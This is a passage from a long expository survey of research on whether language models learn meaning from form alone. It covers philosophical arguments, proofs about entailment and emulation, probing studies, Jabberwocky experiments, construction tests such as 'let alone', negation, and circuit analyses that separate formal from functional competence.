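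The example doesn't support everything Bender and Koller conclude. They also argue that a model trained on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to link the two, couldn't find the dog in a picture. But if dogs often appear with leads and balls in both the text and the photographs, a learner could look for the pairing of words and shapes that fits best. Programs have learned to translate in a comparable way, from separate texts in two languages. Bender and Koller concede that very accurate translation of this kind would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless translation doesn't require understanding. The coin example shows that such matching must fail if the patterns are perfectly symmetrical, but those in real scenes and texts seldom are.

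### Meaning as conceptual role

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), reject the premise that meaning must be a relation to something outside language. They hold that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, known as its conceptual role. "Unicorn" has no referent, but people know that a unicorn has one horn and looks like a horse. Since conceptual roles consist of relations between internal states, they argue that nobody can rule out meaning in a model from its training data alone, without examining how its internal states relate to each other. Similarly, *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) replies to Harnad that meanings may be grounded in other symbols.

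In the coin example, "blick" has the same relations to other words on both islands. If those relations are all there is to meaning, the word means the same on both, even though it refers to copper on one and silver on the other. A defender of conceptual role can accept this and treat reference as a separate matter. The defender could also include in the role what people do when they see or handle a blick, but then a model trained on text has learned only part of the role. This part of the dispute is largely about what counts as meaning.

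In *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer*, Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024) make a claim about performance instead. They argue that language models show that distribution is enough for reasonably human-like language use, especially for inferential competence, Marconi's term for knowing how words connect with other words. A model can't see the letter c, for example, but it can learn that c is round with a segment missing on the right. Zimmerman and colleagues see no obvious reason why such descriptions couldn't become arbitrarily good approximations. That is plausible for answering questions about the letter, but better descriptions wouldn't help the learner choose a coin, because every description in the islanders' language fits the wrong coin on one of the islands.

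Holism is the related view that words get their meanings from relations among many or all of the expressions in a language. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, argues that language models suggest this picture of meaning, but does not claim that their success proves it. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore had objected that holists have no good account of similarity in meaning. Two words may be close in one vector space and far apart in another, and it is unclear which space should count. Grindrod and colleagues reply that researchers compare a word's neighbours, not its position. If "tea" has the same nearest neighbours in two spaces, both represent its meaning in the same way, even if they have different numbers of dimensions.

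Grindrod also considers a newer challenge from sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal vectors down into "features", many of which people can interpret. If the vector for "king" were a sum of features such as masculine, royal and leader, the word might get its meaning from those parts and not from its relations to other words. But the features researchers find seldom look like basic parts of meaning. In a phrase from *Moby-Dick*, the strongest feature for "growing" is one for "grow" and "grown", which hardly breaks the meaning down. A random sample from another model includes features for roofing materials and aviation regulations. Larger autoencoders may also learn a single, less basic feature for "blue square" where smaller ones learned "blue" and "square" separately. Grindrod concludes that features belong in the same network of relations as words. This is a reasonable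 defence of holism as a description of the models, but it does not solve the coin problem, because "blick" has the same neighbours on both islands.

### Reference inherited from other speakers

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen accept that reference is a relation to the world but deny that every speaker has to establish it independently. They draw on the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people in his community could. Kripke argued that a name refers to someone through a chain of uses that leads back to that person. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the history of the text models learn from may be enough for the models' words to refer too. If the people who wrote the text used "dax" for silver coins, a model's "dax" may also refer to silver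 coins.

This is compatible with the coin example, because a word can refer to something that its user can't identify. Two learners could be internally identical even though one refers to silver and the other to copper, and neither would know which coin to pick up. It is harder to say what qualifies someone to inherit a word's reference. If the wind happened to scratch "elm" in the sand, the marks wouldn't refer to anything. Human speakers usually intend to use a word as others do, and it is disputed whether a language model has such an intention or anything that could take its place.

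Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that people call grounding: reference to things in the world, links to perception and action, relations between words, shared understanding in communication, and access to stored facts. They argue that the debate is about reference. They draw on theories in which an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing and has acquired the function of doing so. In their view, training with human feedback can give a model's states this function, because people reward answers that are right about the world. They also hold that neither a body nor visual input is necessary or sufficient for reference.

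Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, argues that this training mainly controls a model's output and leaves its core semantic capabilities largely unaffected, since earlier models had similar capabilities without it. But if a state's function depends on why training preserved it, feedback could give the state a new function without changing it much. Feedback on text still wouldn't teach the learner which coin is a dax, because people on both islands would approve of the same sentences.

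### Learning from assertions

Bender and Koller also describe a test with computer programs. A model is trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but is given no examples of what the programs do when they run. It then has to execute a program. They admit that the test is unfair, and their point is that the training data lack the information it requires.

Programmers write tests into their code, such as "x = 3; assert x == 3" in Python, which checks that x has the value 3. Programmers usually write assertions they expect to pass, so the text contains evidence about what expressions mean. Bender and Koller accept that a model could conceivably learn from such tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

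Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out what a learner could gain from assertions in the best case. The learner may query whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. It must then give each expression a representation that lets another program determine, without further queries, whether two expressions are equal in any context. The paper calls this emulating the language's meaning.

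"Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form" (Merrill et al., 2021) proves that a learner can emulate meaning, by giving expressions the same representation exactly when they have the same value, in every "strongly transparent" language, one in which an expression has the same value wherever it occurs. The learner lists all possible strings in a fixed order and compares the expression with each until it finds one of equal value. In arithmetic, "2+2" and "1+3" would both match "4" first, so both would be represented by the position of "4" in the list. These representations capture which expressions are equal, but not which number "4" refers to.

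Emulation can be impossible if an expression's value depends on its context. Merrill and colleagues consider programs that check whether a number n is less than a hidden number M. If the learner has tested every n up to 1,000 and the answer was always yes, M could be 1,001 or infinite. However many numbers the learner tests, a larger n might give a different answer, so it can never be sure of getting every context right.

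This result depends on a demanding standard, because emulation allows no errors and n has no upper limit. Merrill and colleagues note that if n has a maximum, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range. About 20 questions are enough for numbers up to a million. The difficulty also comes from having finite evidence, and a learner with eyes and hands would face the same problem if it had to infer M from examples. Merrill and colleagues did not claim to prove anything about natural language, though they expected it to be harder to learn than code.

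In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) tested real networks on a small language of logic. Its sentences combine T (true) and F (false) with symbols for "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). The training text consisted of equations between sentences with the same truth value, such as (T∧F)=(F∨F). T and F never appeared alone on one side of an equation, so no equation directly gave a sentence's truth value.

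A model that read from left to right then gave the correct value of new sentences 97 per cent of the time, and a masked model 95 per cent, where guessing would score 50. In a related test, the left-to-right model trained on independently sampled equations stayed at chance unless the training text also paired sentences with themselves, as in a=a. When Wu and colleagues changed the rules so that some symbols altered the meaning of others elsewhere in the sentence, accuracy on new sentences fell to 91 per cent for the left-to-right model and to chance for the masked one.

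These results show that training on form can teach a model to compute correct answers to problems it hasn't seen. They do not show that the model has learned that T means true, because the equations allow the same kind of swap as the coins. Suppose T means false, F means true, and the meanings of ∧ ("and") and ∨ ("or") are exchanged. The equation (T∧F)=(F∨F) then means that true equals true, rather than that false equals false. Every other equation in the training text also remains correct, and so do all the model's answers.

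Wu and colleagues then looked for a kind of context-dependence in English. If Lois Lane doesn't know that Clark Kent is Superman, "Lois Lane believes Superman is a hero" can be true while "Lois Lane believes Clark Kent is a hero" is false. They trained classifiers on vectors from GPT-2 and BERT to tell when swapping two expressions that refer to the same thing preserves a sentence's meaning. On sentences designed to rule out shortcuts, the classifiers did no better than chance. This result covers only what a simple classifier can find in vectors from these two models, released in 2018 and 2019, and isn't evidence of a limit on what can be learned from text.

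### Reading entailment from probabilities

One sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* that entailment can be inferred from a model's probabilities under certain assumptions about speakers.

Their simplest speaker picks at random from all the sentences that are true. Suppose John has no cats, one cat or two cats, with equal probability, and the language has only the sentences "John has no cats", "John has a cat" and "John has two cats". If John has two cats, both of the last two sentences are true, and the speaker picks each half the time. The probabilities of saying two sentences in a row are:

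| First sentence | Second sentence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| two cats | two cats | 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12 |
| two cats | a cat | 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12 |
| a cat | a cat | 1/3 × 1 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/12 |
| a cat | two cats | 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12 |

After "John has two cats", the speaker is as likely to say "John has a cat" as to repeat "John has two cats", so the first sentence entails the second. After "John has a cat", the speaker is not equally likely to say "John has two cats" and to repeat "John has a cat", so "John has a cat" does not entail "John has two cats". In general, for such speakers, x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx), where p(xy) is the probability of saying x and then y.

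Real people don't choose true sentences at random. Merrill and colleagues therefore also considered speakers who follow principles that the philosopher Paul Grice proposed. These speakers say what they believe, prefer sentences that tell the listener more, and avoid long or complicated ones. The listener is assumed to take in everything already said, so repeating it adds no information. For them, x entails y exactly when:

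p(xy) / p(x, end of text) = p(yy) / p(y, end of text)

Roughly, if x entails y, then y is as redundant after x as it is after itself. This equation either holds or doesn't, unlike the degrees of similarity that Bar-Hillel objected to, so under these assumptions distribution can determine what follows from what. The result covers only inference, since a model could satisfy the equation without connecting "cat" to any animal.

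The proof requires a model that has learned the probabilities perfectly. Merrill and colleagues estimated that counting sentences in a corpus of about 10 billion, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, could approximate the test for four-word sentences. Ten-word sentences would require about ten million times as much data. For longer sentences, a model would have to estimate the probabilities of texts it has never seen.

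Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real models, including GPT-2 and Meta's open Llama 2 models. On sets of sentence pairs that people had labelled, it separated entailed sentences from others better than chance, but in the opposite direction to the one predicted. The theory predicts that speakers avoid entailed sentences because they are redundant, but the models gave them higher probabilities. Only some special cases, such as sentences that differ in using "and" or "or", followed the prediction. On the general datasets, models that predicted text better also separated the pairs better.

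The likely reason is that people repeat themselves more than the theory allows. Merrill and colleagues looked for sentences that the five sentences before them already entailed. They found at least about one such sentence in 400 on Wikipedia and one in 50 in a collection of news articles. By their conservative estimate, speakers who avoided redundancy would produce fewer than one in 10,000. People restate things for many reasons, and Merrill and colleagues suggest that one of these, explanation, may account for the reversed direction.

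The reversal makes it harder to know what the models have learned. Entailed sentences may share more words with the text before them, which would raise their probability whether or not a model represents entailment. Bender and Koller cite a 2019 study by McCoy and colleagues in which BERT relied on such overlap in one of the datasets used here. Merrill and colleagues compared their test with a length baseline, but length doesn't measure shared words.

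### Programs and the states they describe

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2024), Charles Jin and Martin Rinard tested more directly whether a model can learn what programs do. Their programs move a robot around a small grid with commands such as "move" and "turn right". They trained a language model to predict the next item in a corpus of these programs. Each program came after several examples of the grid before and after it ran, but the corpus never showed the grid between commands.

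They then trained a probe to read these intermediate states, such as which way the robot was facing after the third command, from the model's internal vectors. The probe became more accurate as the language model's training progressed, which suggests that the model had learned to track the effect of each command.

A probe might succeed by learning to interpret the commands itself. To check this, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands meant, worked out the states that would result, and trained new probes to find those states in the same vectors. If the original probes had been interpreting the commands themselves, the new probes should have done about as well. The new probes did worse, so the vectors must have contained information specific to the original meanings.

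In 2021 Belinda Li and colleagues reported similar results for English text. Their probes could partly recover the changing state of a described scene, such as which beakers still held liquid, from the models' internal vectors. When the researchers edited those vectors to represent a different state, the models tended to continue the text accordingly. This is evidence that the models used the information, which a probe alone can't establish.

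Jin and Rinard's model was trained on text that included inputs and outputs, which Bender and Koller's Java test excludes, so it doesn't refute their claim about code alone. It does answer their doubt about unit tests, because nobody had programmed the model to recognise examples of input and output or told it what they were for, and it was trained only to predict the next item. What the model learned about the commands is limited in the same way as the island learner's knowledge of the coins. If someone reversed east and west on every grid and swapped the meanings of "turn left" and "turn right", the training text would stay the same, so the model couldn't learn from it which command was really a left turn.

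## Experiments that separate form from meaning

In ordinary text, form and meaning vary together, so a language model that continues a sentence sensibly might be relying on what the sentence means, or only on which words tend to follow which. Researchers have tried to separate the two by removing a sentence's meaning while keeping its grammar, or by keeping a grammatical pattern while changing what it means. They have also tracked models during training to find out when the models learn form and when they learn meaning.

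A common way to remove meaning is to replace the content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) with invented ones. Linguists call the result Jabberwocky, after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. Shuffling the content words and dropping the others does the reverse, since it destroys the grammar but leaves familiar words. Together these changes give four conditions, shown here with invented examples:

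| | Grammar kept | Grammar removed |
|---|---|---|
| Known words | The tired farmer sold his horses | horses tired sold farmer |
| Invented words | The blorn fendle gusked his tarves | tarves blorn gusked fendle |

*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) uses all four, and generates invented words with a program that matches each one to the original word's length and letter patterns. It also includes sentences with only one invented word. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) instead replaces words at random with real words from the same narrow grammatical class, such as one past-tense verb with another. This removes most of the information about which content words occur together. The shuffled training corpora of Sinha and colleagues kept that information but lost the grammar.

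### Grammar without sense

In 2018 Kristina Gulordava and colleagues based a test on Chomsky's "colorless green ideas". They took real sentences in which a verb agrees with a distant subject and replaced the content words with random words of the same grammatical class and form. One of their examples is "The colorless green ideas I ate with the chair sleep furiously." A network trained to predict words passed if it gave "sleep" a higher probability than "sleeps".

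The network was correct on about 92 per cent of the original Italian sentences and 86 per cent of the nonsense versions. Italian speakers scored only two or three percentage points higher on each. Sensible content evidently helped both people and the network, but neither depended on it. The network still relied on distributional information, since it had learned from a corpus that "ideas" is a plural noun.

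Newer models also keep some of their grammatical ability when the words are unfamiliar. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) compared grammars whose rules refer to phrases, as in human languages, with artificial ones whose rules refer to a word's position in the string. Models judged sentences more accurately under the phrase-based grammars. This advantage was smaller for "Jabberwocky" sentences, which use invented words, but it remained across the models tested. Many of the artificial neurons that mattered for judging English also mattered for judging Jabberwocky, which suggests that the models use some of the same mechanisms whether or not the words have meaning.

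### Sense without known words

Grammar alone can convey some meaning. A reader can guess from "The rom gorped the blickit to the dax" that the rom caused the blickit to go somewhere. In a 2000 experiment by Bencini and Goldberg, people who sorted sentences by meaning grouped them mainly by sentence pattern rather than by verb.

Gary Lupyan and Blaise Agüera y Arcas reported in 2026 that large language models can recover surprisingly specific meanings from Jabberwocky text. For example, a model translated "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair". That sentence alone could describe thousands of events. A longer passage narrows the possibilities because its prepositions, pronouns and word endings form patterns that differ between, for example, a recipe and a court ruling. A model may also recognise a famous passage from these patterns, so the fairest test uses passages written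 after the model was trained.

Single sentences give models much less information. *CxMP* (2026) tests whether models connect a sentence pattern with its meaning. When invented words replaced the content words, scores fell markedly for every pattern. The drop suggests that the models had relied more on the words than on the pattern. However, a language model splits an invented word into subwords it has rarely seen together, which may disturb its predictions even if it knows the pattern.

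In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) gave models English descriptions of invented languages, without examples. They wanted to test a strong reading of "stochastic parrot", on which surface statistics, such as which symbols tend to occur together, explain everything a language model does. The languages' rules therefore required output that would be very unlikely in ordinary text.

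One experiment used three prompts, each for a story of about 20 sentences. The first asked for an ordinary English story. The second also asked for an ordinary story but included a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. The third gave the same list, described the pairs as the building blocks of a new language, and asked for a story in that language. For each prompt, the table shows the median share of letter pairs that were rare across 50 stories.

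| Model | Ordinary prompt | Pairs listed only | Pairs form a language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen, with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

Showing the models the pairs slightly increased their use, but telling the models to use them had a far larger effect. Another rule added an extra verb to each sentence. All five model set-ups chose verbs less similar to the main one when the prompt stressed that the two should be unrelated. Some models translated sentences exactly as the rules required, even in a system where the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt.

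Letter and word frequencies are a poor explanation for these results. But the models had already learned the English in which the rules were written, so the experiment tests whether they can apply learned meanings to strange forms. It doesn't show how they learned those meanings. Llama, the only model trained only on text prediction, was the weakest. Its stories in the new language did not contain reliably more rare pairs than the stories it wrote after just being shown the list.

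### "Let alone" in a small corpus

A construction is a conventional pairing of a grammatical pattern with a meaning. "Max won't eat shrimp, let alone squid" implies that squid is further along some scale than shrimp, in this case how unlikely Max is to eat it. Nobody could work this out from the usual meanings of "let" and "alone". The construction's grammar is also unusual, since it normally needs a negative word such as "won't" and can't join two complete clauses as "and" can.

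Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Let Alone*, tested whether a model learns both the form and the meaning of the "let alone" construction from about as much language as a child hears. They trained two small transformers on about 100 million words, which included fewer than 300 examples of the construction.

They gave each sentence of N words a score:

S = (1/N) × log [ p(sentence) / (p(word 1) × … × p(word N)) ]

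The fraction is the probability the model gives the sentence divided by the probability expected from the frequencies of its words alone. As with pointwise mutual information, the ratio keeps common words from scoring well merely because they are common.

Each test then compared "let alone" with "and". For example, "Max could lift the red box let alone the blue box" is ungrammatical, while the same sentence with "couldn't" is fine. With "and", both are fine. Suppose that changing "could" to "couldn't" raises S from 2.0 to 2.6 with "let alone" and from 2.5 to 2.6 with "and". The gain is larger with "let alone" (0.6 against 0.1), so the model passes. An item counted as correct only if the model also passed with the colours swapped. A model that guessed would pass each version half the time, so it would get 25 per cent of items correct.

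The test of meaning gave the model the sentence "I couldn't afford the red sunglasses let alone the black sunglasses", followed by a sentence about which pair was more expensive. The correct answer is the black pair. When "and" replaces "let alone", the first sentence gives no reason to prefer either answer. The model passed if its preference for the black pair was at least as strong with "let alone" as with "and".

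Scivetti and colleagues repeated the training after removing various sentences from the corpus. The table gives the percentage of items correct.

| Test | Full corpus | Without "let alone" and similar phrases | Also without "more than" and "less than" | Without any sentence containing "alone" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a negative | 98.6 | 91.9 | 84.9 | 85.5 |
| Can't join complete clauses | 88.1 | 97.6 | 92.1 | 0.0 |
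| Can't follow "It is", as in "It is X let alone Y that ..." | 96.5 | 93.7 | 88.9 | 5.0 |
| Meaning | 4.9 | 9.3 | 11.2 | 3.8 |

The models learned the grammar of "let alone" almost perfectly but showed no sign of having learned its meaning. They did nearly as well on grammar when "let alone" was absent from their training data, so they must have inferred its grammatical restrictions from other sentences. The ordinary uses of words like "let" and "alone" seem to have contributed, since two of the grammar scores fell to zero when "alone" was missing from training. But a model that simply had not learned the restrictions should score about 25 per cent, so the untrained word probably also distorted the comparison in one direction.

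Part of the score for negatives comes from "and" rather than "let alone", since even a model trained on text without the words "let" and "alone" scored 62.9 per cent. Scivetti and colleagues suggest that "and" is slightly less natural after a negative, where English often prefers "or".

The meaning score of 4.9 per cent is also well below chance, which at first suggests that the models had learned the scale backwards. The differences in S were close to zero, however, so the models had hardly any preference. A slight preference for one order of words could produce such a score. The correct answer always names the two objects in reverse order, so a model that leaned a little towards the original order after "let alone" would fail both versions of almost every item. (In the printed examples, the labels for the right and wrong answers are also reversed after "and". If the scoring program did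 the same, the comparison would add up preferences for one order instead of cancelling them.)

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 94 per cent when asked to choose between the two answers, so the items contain enough information for a capable model to answer them. GPT-4.1 is also much larger, had further kinds of training, and answered questions rather than assigning probabilities, so the 89-point difference does not measure the effect of more training text alone.

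### When larger models learn the meaning

The colours in these items may have made the test unnecessarily hard. Being red doesn't suggest that a pair of sunglasses is cheap, so a model might know what "let alone" means and still fail to connect it with price. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) uses items with natural scales. A model reads "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one", followed by a statement that the tiny rock is either easier or harder to lift. The paper tests "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind" in the same way.

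A model could prefer "easier" just because of what it has learned about rocks. The researchers therefore measured the same preference after "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, or a huge one". Suppose that after "let alone" the surprisal of the "harder" sentence is 12 bits and that of the "easier" sentence is 9, a difference of 3. If the difference is only 2 after "or", the construction has strengthened the preference and the model passes. Chance accuracy is 50 per cent. The researchers also balanced the order of the objects and the words in the correct answers, which rules out the kind of bias that might explain the 4.9 per cent.

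They tested 36 models. The table shows six of them, with average scores over the four constructions.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Form | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | 3 billion | 84.9 | 49.6 |
| OPT-125M | 125 million | 180 billion | 98.4 | 50.9 |
| Pythia-410m | 410 million | 260 billion | 99.4 | 52.0 |
| Ettin encoder | 400 million | 2 trillion | 90.0 | 93.3 |
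| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 160 billion | 96.2 | 64.9 |
| Pythia-12b | 12 billion | 260 billion | 96.3 | 96.5 |

Even a model with 400 million parameters, small by current standards, can learn the meaning from text. Nearly all the smaller models scored at or below chance, however much text they were trained on. Larger models generally did better, but not always. For example, an Ettin encoder with a billion parameters scored 71.9, well below the 400-million-parameter version. Size can't explain the large gap between that smaller encoder and Pythia-410m, which has almost the same number of parameters. The amount of training text might explain it, but when a statistical analysis of all the models considered both factors together, only size had a clear effect.

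Scivetti and colleagues also conclude that models trained on human-scale corpora fail. But all 36 models they list were trained on at least 3 billion tokens, so the direct evidence about models trained on 100 million words still comes mainly from the earlier study, which used harder items.

The two studies differ greatly in the amount of evidence available to the models. "Let alone" occurs about 2,900 times per billion tokens in Pythia's training text, close to its rate in the small corpus. In 260 billion tokens, that makes roughly 750,000 occurrences, compared with fewer than 300 in the small corpus. At the same rate, a person who takes in 21 million words a year, Wingfield and Connell's estimate, would meet the phrase about 60 times a year. People evidently need far fewer examples than Pythia had, but they also hear the phrase in situations where they may already know which of two things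 is heavier or more expensive.

To find out when the knowledge appears, the researchers tested Pythia-12b at 19 points during its training. Its scores on form peaked early, and its scores on meaning rose much later. Improvements in meaning correlated with improvements on questions about physical relations between things (0.48), but hardly at all with improvements in form. This fits the idea that a model must learn about weights and sizes before it can use "let alone", but a correlation can't show that one caused the other.

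The model had also learned more than a general association between "let alone" and sensible statements. "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one" implies, absurdly, that the tiny rock is harder to lift. In such cases, Pythia-12b shifted its predictions towards the absurd conclusion, though less reliably than towards a sensible one. Two smaller Ettin models improved on sensible items early in training and on absurd ones only much later.

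Models may appear to learn form before meaning partly because of how the tests are designed. The grammar tests only require a model to detect that a sentence is odd, while the meaning tests require it to draw a conclusion from one sentence and apply it to the next. Scivetti and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of test involve different parts of grammar, and they don't claim to have proved that models must learn form and meaning separately.

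### One pattern with two meanings

"He hammered the metal flat" and "I bought the apples fresh" have the same pattern of noun, verb, noun and adjective. Linguists call the first sentence resultative, because the hammering made the metal flat, and the second depictive, because the apples were already fresh when they were bought.

Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, asked models whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Their first test set had 435 items about eight constructions, including resultatives with unusual verbs, such as "I brushed my hair smooth." The second had 99 items about sentences that look like five of those constructions but mean something else. For instance, given a sentence about an emperor who "buried scholars alive", a model has to reject the statement that burying them caused them to be alive.

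| | First set | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 58% |
| OpenAI o1 | 90% | 46% |
| Llama 3 70B | 74% | 52% |

GPT-4o, for example, classified "I bought the apples fresh" as contradicting the statement that the apples were completely fresh beforehand. Scivetti and colleagues argue that models apply the meaning of the more common construction to the rarer one, but this remains a hypothesis because they couldn't measure how common each construction was in the models' training text.

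With 99 items, a score of 58 per cent could easily be ten points too high or too low, but even ten points more would leave it below the human score. The human score, however, measures how often a second researcher agreed with the intended answers, not how ordinary readers would do.

More examples of the first set's constructions barely helped models with the look-alikes. *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning* (Mackintosh, Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on thousands of generated examples. Its score rose from 57 to 66 per cent on the first set, but only from 33, which is chance, to 39 on the look-alikes. GPT-4o went from 64 to 65 with three examples in its prompt. The training examples included constructions such as the resultative but not the depictive, so the result doesn't show whether a model could learn the difference from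 examples of both.

The two constructions share a grammatical pattern but not a distribution in Harris's sense. Verbs like "hammer" and "brush", which describe doing something to a surface, occur with adjectives like "flat" and "smooth", while "buy" and "fresh" follow a different pattern of co-occurrence. A model with good enough information about these combinations could distinguish the sentences. The low scores are therefore evidence about what certain models had learned by 2024, not about what information distribution contains.

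### Negation

Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning while barely changing its form. In 2020 Allyson Ettinger gave BERT sentences such as "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___". BERT gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one in every simple affirmative sentence and in none of the negative ones, so "bird" was more probable than "tree" in both examples.

BERT failed to predict true statements here, but it was trained to predict what people write, and hardly anyone writes "A robin is not a tree". It did much better on a small set of sentences closer to what people might say. The robin sentences show that a model's probabilities can be a poor guide to truth, but BERT knew more about "not" than they suggest.

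The grammar of negation is easier for models than its meaning. English allows "No customer has ever complained" but not "The customer has ever complained". In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) tested five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on such sentences and found them quite competent. The small models trained on 100 million words likewise learned that "let alone" needs a negative without learning what it means.

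Larger models appear to have both, though some of the evidence is ambiguous. In *Beyond Memorization*, the false statements about resultatives contain an explicit negative, such as "The hammering did not cause the metal to become flat." GPT-4o and o1 answered about nine in ten items in that set correctly. They may have understood the negation or treated "not" as a sign of contradiction. That shortcut would fail on the sentence about the scholars, where the false statement contains no "not", so it might explain some of the drop on the look-alikes. However, Scivetti and colleagues report that models did better on statements written without a template, which counts against this explanation.

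### Separate circuits for form and function

Abilities that can be separated in tests might also be separate inside a model. In 2024 Kyle Mahowald and colleagues distinguished formal competence, the ability to get the form of language right, from functional competence, the abilities people need to do things with language. These include reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. They argued that language models had much better formal than functional competence.

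The distinction comes from research on the brain. Certain regions, known as the language network, respond more to sentences than to lists of invented words, and do not respond this way to mathematics or computer code. Some neuroscientists think this account relies too heavily on one kind of brain imaging, and others doubt that formal and functional language use can be separated at all.

Mahowald and colleagues count the meanings of individual words as formal, so the boundary they draw is not quite the one between form and meaning. Knowing that a rose is a flower counts as formal knowledge, as does knowing that "keys" takes a plural verb. The language network also responds to both grammar and word meaning.

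Mahowald and colleagues suggested that models might improve at functional tasks if they kept the two kinds of competence as separate as the brain does. Hanna and colleagues examined whether such a separation had arisen during training. For each of several tasks, they found a circuit, a small part of the network that is enough to perform the task. To find the circuit for verb agreement, they used pairs such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet". They ran the model on the first phrase but replaced the signals on all connections outside the proposed circuit with those produced by the second. If the model still predicted "are", the circuit was enough to perform the task.

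They measured how much of the model's performance survived:

F = (m(circuit) − m(corrupted)) / (m(full model) − m(corrupted))

Here m might be the probability of a plural verb minus that of a singular one. If m is 0.8 for the full model, −0.8 when everything is corrupted and 0.56 for the circuit, then F = 1.36 / 1.6 = 0.85. For each task, Hanna and colleagues chose the smallest circuit with an F of at least 0.85. The circuit for verb agreement contained about 0.7 per cent of a model's connections on average.

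They then compared the circuits by overlap, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. They also measured F when using one task's circuit to perform another task. The table gives medians across pairs of tasks.

| Pair of tasks | Overlap | F on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
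| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

Judged by overlap, the models have nothing like a single language network, since circuits for two formal tasks share hardly more connections than circuits for a formal and a functional task. The second measure does separate the two kinds, because a circuit performs better on other tasks of its own kind, although an F of 0.11 is still very poor. When Hanna and colleagues grouped the tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks ended up in the same group, including completing "Roses are a type of" with "flower". The little separation in these models therefore places simple facts about word meaning with grammar, apart from reasoning and tracking a situation.
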